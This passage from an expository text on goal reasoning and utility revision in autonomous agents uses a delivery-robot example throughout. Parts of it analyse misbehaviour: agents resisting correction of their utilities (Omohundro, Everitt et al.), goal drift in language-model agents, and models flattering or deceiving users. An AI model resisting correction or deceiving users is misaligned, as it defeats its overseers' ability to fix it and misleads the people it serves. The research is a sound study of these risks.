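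Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. It can't know in advance when that will be, but it may know when reconsidering would be useless. The delivery robot can see the office door only from position 8, so at positions 4 to 7 it has no reason to reconsider whether the door is open.

### The life cycle of a goal

Keeping a goal and dropping it aren't the only options. On its first trip, the robot stopped delivering in order to recharge and then carried on. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* defines the states a goal can be in and how it moves between them, both for achievement goals and for maintenance goals:

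| Step | What the agent does | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Lists the goal as pending, without acting on it | The agent's own motives, a commitment to another agent, or a step in a plan |
| Activate | Looks for a plan, or starts monitoring the condition it has to maintain | The goal's precondition is true and the agent decides to start |
| Suspend | Pauses work on the goal | The agent decides to, for instance because another goal is more pressing |
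| Resume | Makes the goal pending or active again, or returns to monitoring | A condition for reconsidering the goal becomes true, or the agent decides to |
| Abort | Cleans up, then discards the goal | The agent decides to |
| Drop | Discards the goal and its plans at once | The goal succeeds or fails, or the agent decides to |

The difference between aborting and dropping matters if the agent has started work. A Mars rover that aborts an experiment notifies mission control first. If the delivery robot dropped its delivery goal halfway along the corridor, the parcel would stay in its tray. To abort the goal, the robot would have to take the parcel back to the mail room.

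Resuming a goal can also go wrong, because the world may have changed. Suppose the robot suspends its delivery at position 4, when the rest of its plan is to move right four times and put the parcel down. If it resumed that plan after charging at position 0, it would only get back to position 4 and would leave the parcel in the corridor. The agent therefore has to check whether an old plan still works before continuing, and make a new one if it doesn't.

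Activating a maintenance goal, by contrast, produces no action until something threatens the condition. One example is a rover that must keep its battery at 10% or more. If the charge falls below that level, the rover adopts a goal to charge to at least 30%, and if it predicts that the charge will fall too low, it adopts a goal to charge to at least 60%. After achieving either goal, it goes back to monitoring the battery. MADbot's thresholds create goals only after a limit has been passed, whereas a prediction could have made its rover recharge at waypoint 5, before it left with exactly 40 units.

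If the agent can't find a plan for an achievement goal, it drops the goal. It could suspend the goal instead, in case a plan turns up later, but it might then accumulate many suspended goals. Dropping the goal would be too strict for the delivery robot if the office were closed only for lunch. Any change to a goal takes priority over carrying out plans, so the robot doesn't make another move towards the office after deciding to suspend the delivery.

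This scheme specifies what happens after the agent decides to suspend or abort a goal, but not how it decides. The decision appears among the agent's beliefs, for example as "suspend goal 3". A designer could use the scheme to organise *G*, but would still need a rule for making these decisions.

Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, describe a similar life cycle and list what a robot can do when something unexpected affects its current goal. If the delivery robot finds the office door shut, their options would look like this:

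- Adjust its expectations, by allowing more time for the delivery.
- Repair the plan, by adding a wait before "put down".
- Make a new plan for the same goal, such as asking someone inside to open the door.
- Defer the goal until the afternoon.
- Replace the goal with a new one, such as "parcel back in the mail room".

Only the last two change what the robot is currently trying to achieve. In Fulbright's terms, *model* or *learn* could handle the first, and *action* could handle the next two, without any need for *alter*.

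### Prioritised goals

An agent can decide which goals should be active by ranking them. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) gives each goal its own priority level and allows goals to conflict. The agent goes down the list from the top, making a goal active if at least one possible future satisfies it together with all the active goals above it, and inactive otherwise. It repeats this after every event, and inactive goals stay on the list unless the agent explicitly drops them.

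Suppose the delivery robot is at position 4 with 9 units of charge and has three goals, in this order:

1. End the day at the dock.
2. Get the parcel into the office within 10 steps.
3. Have a full battery within 10 steps.

The first goal is possible, so it becomes active. The second becomes inactive because it conflicts with the first. Going on to the office and then back to the dock would take 12 units, and going back to charge first would take 15 steps. The third goal is compatible with the first, since the robot can reach the dock in four steps and charge fully in three more, so it becomes active.

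Now suppose a technician swaps in a full battery. The robot can deliver the parcel in four steps and return to the dock with 8 units left, so all three goals are compatible and the delivery becomes active again. If the robot had dropped the delivery goal when it was blocked, it would have returned to the dock with the parcel still in its tray.

A goal can also return because a more important one has become impossible. In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. It believes that it can be both rich and happy, but that the PhD is incompatible with either, so at first it pursues wealth and happiness. When it goes bankrupt, wealth becomes impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive, even though happiness is still possible and the agent never dropped it. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent is less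 committed to its intentions than Bratman's theory requires, and that one could accuse it of wasting resources by reconsidering everything at each step.

In return, the agent maximises its utility, as they claim, but only for certain utility functions. Another agent with the same three goals might value the PhD at 5, wealth at 4 and happiness at 3. It would pursue only the PhD, although wealth and happiness together are worth 7. With values of 4, 2 and 1, the PhD would be the right choice. The method is sure to find the best combination if every goal is worth at least as much as all the goals below it put together. It then works like the strict priority for safety described earlier.

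Khan and Lespérance's method also ignores probability, because it requires only that some possible future satisfies the goal. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance that the shut office door would open before closing time, waiting was worth 3.6 and letting the mail room send the parcel another way was worth 4. If the robot's top-ranked goal is to deliver the parcel itself, the method keeps that goal active because the door might open. The robot therefore waits, and would still wait if the chance were 1% and waiting were worth only 2.08.

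Khan and Lespérance present their agent as an ideal and set aside whether a real one could do the calculations. Their framework gives *alter* two clear operations. Adopting a goal at some level moves every goal at that level or below down by one. Dropping a goal removes it and every goal on the list that implies it. If the robot stores the subgoal "door open" as "door open and parcel in office", dropping the delivery also removes the subgoal.

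### Goal-driven autonomy

Ranking a list of goals doesn't produce new ones. Goal-driven autonomy is a framework for agents that form goals in response to surprises. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced it together with an agent called ARTUE, short for "Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events". Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a parcel to the office and its tray becomes empty at position 5. The agent would go through five steps:

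1. Expect. The robot's plan predicts that the parcel will be in the tray until it reaches the office.
2. Detect a discrepancy. The weight sensor shows an empty tray.
3. Explain it. The parcel may have fallen out, or someone may have taken it.
4. Form a new goal. If the parcel fell, the robot should find it. If someone took it, the robot should tell the mail room.
5. Choose among goals. The robot compares the new goal with its existing ones, such as recharging, and decides which to pursue.

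The third step distinguishes this loop from a simple trigger. A rule such as "if the tray is empty, search the corridor" would respond the same way to both causes and send the robot looking for a parcel that was no longer there. But if the explanation is wrong, the robot would adopt a goal that doesn't fit the situation.

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in three scenarios in a Navy training simulation, which McKenney and Ruml (2023) describe in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*. In one, the agent's ship is identifying other vessels when a hidden submarine attacks, and the agent adds the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In another, the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises, so the agent has to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, the agent hunts a submarine that is laying mines. Molineaux and colleagues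 report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed to its performance.

ARTUE depends heavily on what its designers wrote in advance. It uses domain-specific rules to turn explanations into goals and ranks those goals by fixed intensity levels. If the rules for the storm scenario hadn't covered people on a sinking ship, an explanation of the disaster would not have led to a rescue goal. The designers have to foresee the kind of event, but not when it will happen.

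The agent may also have too many possibilities to choose from in the last two steps. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) consider an agent that could either change its current goal to a similar but achievable one or form a new goal to take advantage of an opportunity. If the office is closed, for example, the robot could take its parcel to the office next door or collect another parcel waiting nearby. They call balancing these options an important open problem, propose a procedure for such choices, and report evidence that it works.

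An agent may also run out of valid goals. MADbot's second design does nothing if it has no instructions. La VIDA, another design for a goal-reasoning agent, instead looks for new goals when all its old ones become invalid.

### Planning without separate goal reasoning

McKenney and Ruml argue that an agent doesn't need a separate system for choosing goals. In their approach, the designer assigns a cost to each kind of bad event, and the agent's only goal is to minimise the total cost. A planner finds the lowest-cost plan, and any change of goal is a change in that plan.

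Their planner uses hindsight optimisation. At each step, it samples possible states of the world that fit what the agent has observed. For each action, it finds the lowest-cost continuation from each sampled state, as if it knew that state for certain. It then picks the action with the lowest average cost across the samples.

In one test, a Navy ship protects cargo ships from submarines that it can detect only from a neighbouring square. The penalty is 1 for each move, 20 for each hit on a cargo ship and 80 for losing a cargo ship. If a submarine will hit a cargo ship in 3 of 30 sampled worlds unless the Navy ship moves one square closer, staying still has an expected penalty of 3/30 × 20 = 2, so moving is better. If this happens in only one of the 30 worlds, the expected penalty for staying is 0.67, so staying is better. The ship therefore starts patrolling when the risk is high enough,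 although nobody gave it a goal or a rule to patrol.

McKenney and Ruml ran this planner three times in each of 200 random worlds, for 30 time steps per run. Each world was a 7 × 7 grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. For each decision, the planner sampled 30 worlds and planned five steps ahead. Its average cost was lower than that of ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route, or patrolled and responded to nearby attacks. Only a version of the planner that could see every submarine did better. The planner did this well even though it wrongly assumed that each submarine hunted a single cargo ship until the ship sank. The submarines in the simulation actually switched to easier targets.

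A planner that never updated its beliefs about the submarines' locations also did much better than the patrols that responded to attacks. Most of the advantage therefore came from looking ahead in many possible worlds rather than from learning where the submarines were.

These results show that a planner can produce behaviour that looks like adopting and changing goals. They don't show that it performs as well as ARTUE, because McKenney and Ruml compared it only with simple strategies and not with any goal-driven autonomy agent. They also used a small grid world and gave the planner unlimited planning time. But they make a fair point that the earlier finding that ARTUE got worse without its goal-reasoning component doesn't show that every agent needs one.

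Hindsight optimisation assigns no value to finding out which sampled world is the real one, because it plans in each as if that world were fully known. In the earlier example, where the delivery robot had either 10 or 14 units, the planner would calculate an average of 8 with or without a test of the robot's exact charge, so it would have no reason to choose the test. McKenney and Ruml note that other planners could replace theirs, including approximate POMDP methods, which can account for the value of information.

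With a planner, the designer doesn't have to write a rule for each surprise but still has to set the costs. A planner that assigns no cost to people drowning would ignore a sinking ship, just as ARTUE would without the right rule.

### Goal drift

In all these designs, goals change by a rule that someone intended, but an agent's behaviour can also move away from its goal without such a rule. Suppose a few unlucky gauge readings lead the delivery robot to overestimate how much charge a move uses. A trip from the dock to the office and back takes 16 moves, so with a full battery of 20 units, the robot will attempt the trip only if its estimate is 1.25 units per move or less. If the estimate rises to 1.3, the robot stops making deliveries. If it then stays at the dock, it never gets the readings that would correct the estimate.

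*G* still contains the delivery goal, and *alter* has never changed it, but someone watching the robot would think it had given up. An engineer could find the cause by comparing *G* with the robot's behaviour and then checking *K*. This is harder with an agent based on a language model. Its goal is usually just text in its instructions, so researchers have to infer drift from what the agent does.

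In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues published an early measurement of how far language-model agents drift from their goals. They gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock-trading task, then exposed them to pressure towards competing objectives. All the models drifted to some extent. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting. Drift was associated with a tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, which grew as the text got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how much current models drift.

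To measure drift, researchers also have to rule out good reasons for changing goals. A single-minded agent should stop pursuing a goal that has become impossible, and an open-minded one should also stop when the person who set the goal cancels it. A fair test therefore needs a goal that stays achievable and that nobody cancels. It also needs instructions that make clear which goal comes first. Otherwise, an agent that responds to a competing goal may only be ranking the goals differently from the researchers.

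## By what standard an agent could revise its own utilities

On the delivery robot's first trip, *assess* received the contents of all the robot's stores, including its current utilities, and raised the value of recharging from 2 to 12. The signature of *assess* would also have allowed it to return 2 for delivery and 50 for photographing the corridor. Fulbright's model doesn't specify what makes one set of new utilities better than another.

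*Learn* is easier to check because events can show that the robot's beliefs are wrong, as the worn battery did. No sensor reading could show in the same way that a delivery is worth 9 rather than 10.

If a change in the utility of recharging only reflects rising urgency, the robot can judge it by its effect on later deliveries, because recharging is a means to them. A change in what the robot values as an end can't be checked this way. The robot could judge it by its old utilities, its new ones or some further standard, and these often give conflicting answers.

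### Why a utility maximiser would keep its utilities

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

The argument assumes that the system can predict the effects of its actions, that it can change its own program, and that it judges every action, including such a change, by the utility function it has now. With a new function, the system would work toward something else from then on, which would normally count as a loss under its present function. For example, if an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would work against what it had wanted before.

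In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, Omohundro also defends the assumption that the system has a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste energy driving in circles, and other agents could exploit it. He expects that a system able to rewrite itself will remove such flaws until it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but an agent that can't compare two outcomes needn't go in circles.

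Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a stored function whose value is zero. It might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting a part it never expects to use. An agent might also change its utilities to make a threat credible. Suppose another robot keeps occupying the dock because the delivery robot always gives way, which cuts the delivery robot's total from 10 deliveries to 6. If the delivery robot came to value retaliation for its own sake, and the other robot could tell, the other robot might stay away. That would restore the four lost deliveries, so the change would be a gain by the delivery robot's present utilities.

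### Three ways to judge a change

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. An agent whose behaviour merely changes as it learns isn't modifying itself in this sense, because a single policy covers all of that behaviour. The same is true of an agent whose designer fixed its *assess* rule in advance.

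Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which evaluate a change differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, and predicts its own behaviour as if the change would have no effect on it.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but it predicts that its future self will act on the new one.

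At time *t*, a hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> γ<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, where *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is the utility function in force at step *k*. The other two agents maximise the expected value of Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> γ<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, and differ from each other only in how they predict later actions.

Suppose the delivery robot's utility function gives it one point per delivery. It could switch to a function that gives one point per photograph and nothing for deliveries. If it doesn't switch, it will make 10 deliveries and take no photographs. If it does, it will make 2 deliveries and take 30 photographs. Ignoring discounting, the three evaluations are:

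| Agent | Predicted value of keeping | Predicted value of switching | Choice | Deliveries it actually makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 30 | Switches | 2 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 2 |
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Keeps | 10 |

The hedonistic robot's choice depends on treating a point for a photograph as equal to a point for a delivery. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so a designer could just as well give 0.3 points per photograph. Switching would then score only 9, so the robot would keep its old function.

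Everitt and colleagues fix the scale by limiting every utility function to values between 0 and 1 at each step. They prove that it is then optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. In one of their examples, a chess program finds a bug that lets it make this change, and its moves then no longer affect its utility. In the worst case, such an agent would act only to survive so that it keeps receiving its new utilities.

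The ignorant robot has no preference either way, so it might switch by accident and lose eight deliveries.

The realistic robot keeps its utilities, as Omohundro's argument predicts. Changing them can't benefit it, because it can already do anything its altered self would do. If its present utility function gave photographs some value, for example, it could take some without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, all its later actions will also be optimal by its original utility function. It may still modify itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

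The proof assumes that a modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions. The robot that scares its rival away from the dock violates this assumption, because the rival responds to the robot's utilities directly.

The agent must also know which actions will change its utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) points out that no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore do so by mistake. A realistic agent might also take the risk deliberately. Suppose a software update would raise the robot's total from 10 deliveries to 12, but has a probability *p* of making it value photographs instead. Installing the update is worth 12(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is more than 10 if *p* is below 20%.

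Realistic evaluation preserves whatever utility function the agent starts with, including a bad one. If the designer forgot to give medicines a higher value than other parcels, a realistic robot would resist the correction. If the designer wanted it to acquire its utilities gradually, it would have a reason to stop the process early. Everitt and colleagues add that it might also stop exploring, since trying untested actions usually lowers expected utility.

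A designer could avoid some of these problems by giving the robot the fixed goal of doing what the mail room staff want. The numbers in *U* would then be estimates of their wishes, and *assess* could correct those estimates from evidence, just as *learn* corrects beliefs. But this works only if "what the mail room staff want" keeps a clear meaning as the robot learns, and if someone decides what should happen when the staff's wishes change.

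### When a goal loses its meaning

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) disputes the claim that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He argues that an agent has to interpret its goal in terms of its understanding of the world, so the two aren't separate. His main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips. Totschnig asks whether such an AI would still count an object as a paper clip once there was no paper left and no people to clip it.

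More precise wording doesn't fully solve this problem, since technical terms depend on theories that may be wrong. Suppose someone today received an old instruction to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. They could follow what the writer meant and conclude that the task was impossible, or try to work out what the writer would have wanted if he or she had known modern chemistry.

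An agent may adopt a new model of the world in which its old utility function is no longer well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states are good.

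De Blanc proposes translating the utility function by working out which old states each new state resembles. If φ(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) is the probability with which new state *s*<sub>1</sub> maps to old state *s*<sub>0</sub>, the new utility is

*U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*s*<sub>0</sub></sub> φ(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) *U*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

To find φ, a program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back and compares it with the original model's own prediction. It also compares the two models' predicted percepts. The best pair has the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc calculates using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much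 one probability distribution differs from another.

He tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle position about half with each of the two old middle positions. The right end therefore still has a utility of 1, and every other position has 0.

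The translation is less obvious if the goal was to stand at the third of the four positions. The same map then gives a utility of 1 to the new fourth position and about 0.5 to the new third. These utilities are right if the agent was supposed to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it was supposed to be two steps from the left. The structure of the two models doesn't determine which the designer wanted.

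De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models. A realistic agent also can't check the translation against its old utility function, because that function gives no values for the new states. Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because its utilities are defined on sequences of actions and percepts, which don't change when the agent replaces its model. Hibbard's utilities refer to the contents of a learned model, so the problem can still arise for them.

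### Deeper values

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would ask whether its goal was valid. It would understand that a goal gets its authority from a higher value and that a goal without one is "irrelevant and moot", so it would adopt goals based on the values it recognised. He expects it to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. On this view, *assess* should revise the agent's utilities to match its best understanding of what is valuable.

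Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it doesn't show that understanding a value would motivate an agent to pursue it. The realistic robot could learn everything philosophers have written about the source of value and still judge every option by the number of deliveries. One could define general intelligence to include being motivated by such reasons, but a designer might still be able to build a very capable agent that wasn't general in that sense.

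Dennis considers an agent with a hierarchy of utility functions. A lower function might reward making paper clips, and a higher one that rewards serving humanity might lead the agent to replace it once there are enough paper clips. The higher function gives the agent a standard for changing the lower one, but nothing in the hierarchy can revise the function at the top. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that this agent is fully autonomous, but doubts the distinction matters when the agent can change its other goals so flexibly.

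Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* gives a more detailed account of how an agent could correct its values, beginning with how to store them. Even 300 yes-or-no features give about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far too many to rank, so the agent stores values for individual features and adds them. It needs extra entries for combinations whose values don't add up this way, such as vanilla ice cream right after a dill pickle, which is worth less than usual. A few hundred entries may then be enough.

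These stored values can be wrong. In one of Pollock's examples, a woman expects to love foreign travel, but the flights bore her and she hates the food. She should lower the value she gives to travel, because she doesn't like the situations it puts her in. Pollock calls this feeling about one's present situation "situation-liking". The correct entry for a feature is the average total change in situation-liking that it causes over time. If the delivery robot had a similar signal, and photographs had an entry of 5 but raised the signal by a total of only 1 on average, *assess* should lower the entry to 1.

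Pollock also corrects for false beliefs. A machine might make a physicist believe that they had discovered a unified theory, but their satisfaction wouldn't give the experience the value of a real discovery. The value of the situation depends on how much the physicist would like it if they knew all the relevant facts.

This gives *assess* something to check its results against, but the agent's likings can also change. Pollock thinks people acquire many of them through conditioning, without judging that the new likings are better. He also evaluates a plan by how much the agent will like its situation at each moment for the rest of its life. An agent that could change its likings would therefore evaluate the change much as a hedonistic agent does. Correcting its beliefs wouldn't prevent this, because a robot that had made itself enjoy taking photographs really would enjoy it.

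*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values can't be reduced to a single utility function. Evolution produced many mechanisms for telling good from bad, at different times and for different contexts. If these mechanisms have no common measure, a person who revises a value may be letting one mechanism override another. The argument makes a simple utility function implausible, but a fixed function could still take the context as an input, as the battery rule does with the charge.

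The paper also concludes that AI doesn't value survival or growth at others' expense because, unlike living things, it has no drive to maintain itself. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, since keeping the same utility function helps an agent achieve almost any goal it already has.

### Choosing for a later self

People face a similar problem when a decision, such as whether to have a child, may change what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people often can't compare the options by expected utility, because they can't know in advance what the new life will be like or what they will value in it. She suggested they could instead ask whether they want to find out. The robot's choice was easier because it knew its new utility function and the number of photographs it would take.

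Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposed in 2019 that people should use a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the delivery robot gives its present self a weight of *w* and its later self a weight of 1 − *w*. Keeping its utilities is worth 10 to both selves, and switching is worth an average of 2*w* + 30(1 − *w*), so the robot should switch if *w* is less than about 0.71. This is a compromise between realistic and hedonistic evaluation. It requires a choice of weights and a common unit for deliveries and photographs.

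Carroll and colleagues face the same conflict with AI systems that influence their users' preferences. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. They compare eight objectives that the system could have:

| Objective | Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
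| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can prevent the person from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve them further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
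| Myopic reward | The next step only | Reduces ability without ruling out harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | No set of preferences may rate the result below inaction | May permit only inaction |

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of completed responses, which resembles the final-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why the models sometimes flatter or deceive users.

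The initial-reward objective resembles realistic evaluation, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the person's initial preferences. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant with this objective would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although each step is worth −10 by his later preferences. The assistant can keep acting on Derek's initial preferences after he has abandoned them. A realistic robot can't keep acting on its own initial utilities after they change, because its later actions depend on the utilities it has then.

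Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. A short horizon can remove the incentive to change someone's preferences slowly. But a system that considers only the next step may recommend clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly beneficial. If it were applied to the delivery robot's own utilities, with inaction meaning no switch, it would rule out switching to photographs, because the robot would be eight deliveries worse off, judged by its original function. It would allow a change that left the robot making 10 deliveries and taking 30 photographs. For Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist, it permits only inaction, because his two sets of preferences disagree so strongly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive best policy when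 preferences change, but they note that people usually help one another acceptably without one.

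## What the formal models leave out

Fulbright's tuple lacks a standard for revising utilities, among other things. Some of the gaps are notational errors that take one line to correct, but filling the others requires deciding what kind of agent to build.

### Gaps in the tuple

Fulbright describes *T* in his text as the subset of the environment that an agent can perceive, but in his figure as partitions of *S*. A partition fits the delivery robot better, because its sensors respond in all 1,386 states but cannot distinguish states within the same cell. If *T* were a subset, the robot would perceive only some of those states. Strictly, *T* should be a single partition, and a percept is one of its 96 cells.

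*U* is a set of utility values, but the definition doesn't specify what they are values of. If *U* contains the numbers from 0 to 12, *assess* might return 12, and nothing in the definition connects that number with recharging rather than delivery.

*G* is the set of goals the agent is trying to achieve, and *alter* returns a member of *G*, so read literally it can only pick a goal the agent already has. A robot with the goals of delivering and recharging could never adopt "parcel back in the mail room". Similarly, *learn* can return only a statement that is already in *K*. *Action* receives only one goal and one utility value, so it can't weigh delivery against recharging. The robot's first trip made sense only because each function received the whole contents of the stores.

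None of the functions receives the action the agent has just taken, although the belief-state update and Q-learning both need it. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, and it finds that it is still at position 4. It should conclude that the wheels slipped if it had tried to move, but it has learned nothing about them if it had waited.

The tuple also has no time index, which is why the signatures allowed the robot to turn round a cycle late, and no probabilities.

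The largest gap is that nothing connects *action* with *G* or *U*. A function that always returns "wait" has the right signature, and so does one that always picks the worst action for the agent's goals. A robot using either function would still count as goal-driven and utility-based.

### A repaired version

In the version below, capital letters stand for everything possible and small letters for what holds at time *t*. *K* is the set of all statements the agent could store, and *k*<sub>*t*</sub> is the subset it stores now. *O* is the set of percepts. The function *u*<sub>*t*</sub> assigns a number to every goal in *G*. The symbol ~ means the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right.

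*o*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ see(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = model(*m*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*k*<sub>*t*</sub> = learn(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*g*<sub>*t*</sub> = alter(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

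*u*<sub>*t*</sub> = assess(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = action(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ~ do(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

These lines still allow the robot to wait forever. To rule that out, one can require *action* to return the *a* that maximises

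Σ *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) P(agent achieves *x* | *m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *k*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*)

where the sum covers every goal *x* in *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

This requirement can change what the other functions have to do. At position 4 on its first trip, the robot valued delivery at 10 and recharging at 2, until *assess* raised the value of recharging to 12. If a late delivery counts in full, turning round achieves both goals and is worth 10 + 2 = 12 even at the old values, while going on achieves only the delivery and is worth 10. A robot that maximised the total value of the goals it achieved would have turned round without *assess*. The original robot needed the new value only because it was pursuing whichever single goal had the highest value.

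| Gap | Repair | Notation or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| *T* is both a subset and a partition | Use a set of percepts | Notation |
| *Alter* and *learn* return what the agent already has | Return a new subset of everything possible | Notation, but someone must list what is possible |
| No time index | Add subscripts | Notation, except that the order of the updates is a choice |
| The last action is missing | Give it to *model* | A choice, but the agent can always ignore the extra input |
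| No probabilities | Let *see* and *do* return distributions | A choice, and someone must supply the numbers |
| *U* has no object | Give each goal a number | A choice, since states or runs could have the numbers instead |
| *Action* need not serve *G* or *U* | Maximise the weighted sum | A choice, since strict priority would also connect them |

Other formal models avoid some of these problems. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) describes an agent as a probability distribution over its next action, given the history so far. A goal is a function from histories to rewards, so it is clear what the rewards apply to. But the paper defines a "goal-seeking agent" only as one that receives goals as an extra input, so an agent that ignored those goals would also fit the definition.

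### Any behaviour maximises some utility

Even the requirement to maximise expected utility excludes less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who built on earlier observations. Take any policy π and define a utility function over runs:

*U*<sub>π</sub>(*r*) = 1 if π could produce the run *r*, and 0 otherwise

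An agent that follows π always gets a utility of 1, and no agent can do better. If π always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, any agent that departs from it in a situation that can arise does worse. The example is a creature that only twitches on the ground. The delivery robot that shuttled endlessly between the dock and position 4 would also count as optimal. In the repaired tuple, *G* only has to contain the goal "produce one of these runs".

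Despite this argument, expected utility can still be useful to a designer, who normally chooses the utility function first and then looks for a policy. But the argument does show that we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless there is some limit on what the utility can depend on. Such limits do exclude some tasks. For instance, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction". But a limit isn't enough if the utility function can be flat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classic result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

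Beliefs and goals are just as easy to find in simple objects. The slides *Intelligent Agents* quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's remark that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent. It transmits current whenever it believes people want it to, and they tell it what they want by flicking it. Fulbright's tuple can describe this agent. *G* contains "give people current when they want it", *M* contains "they want it" and "they don't", and *learn*, *alter* and *assess* return what they received.

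Shoham objects that describing the switch as an agent "does not buy us anything", since people understand the switch well enough to describe its mechanism more simply. The slides also quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought that ascribing mental qualities to a system is most useful when its structure is not fully known. On this view, whether to call something an agent depends on how much the description helps.

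### Agents and devices

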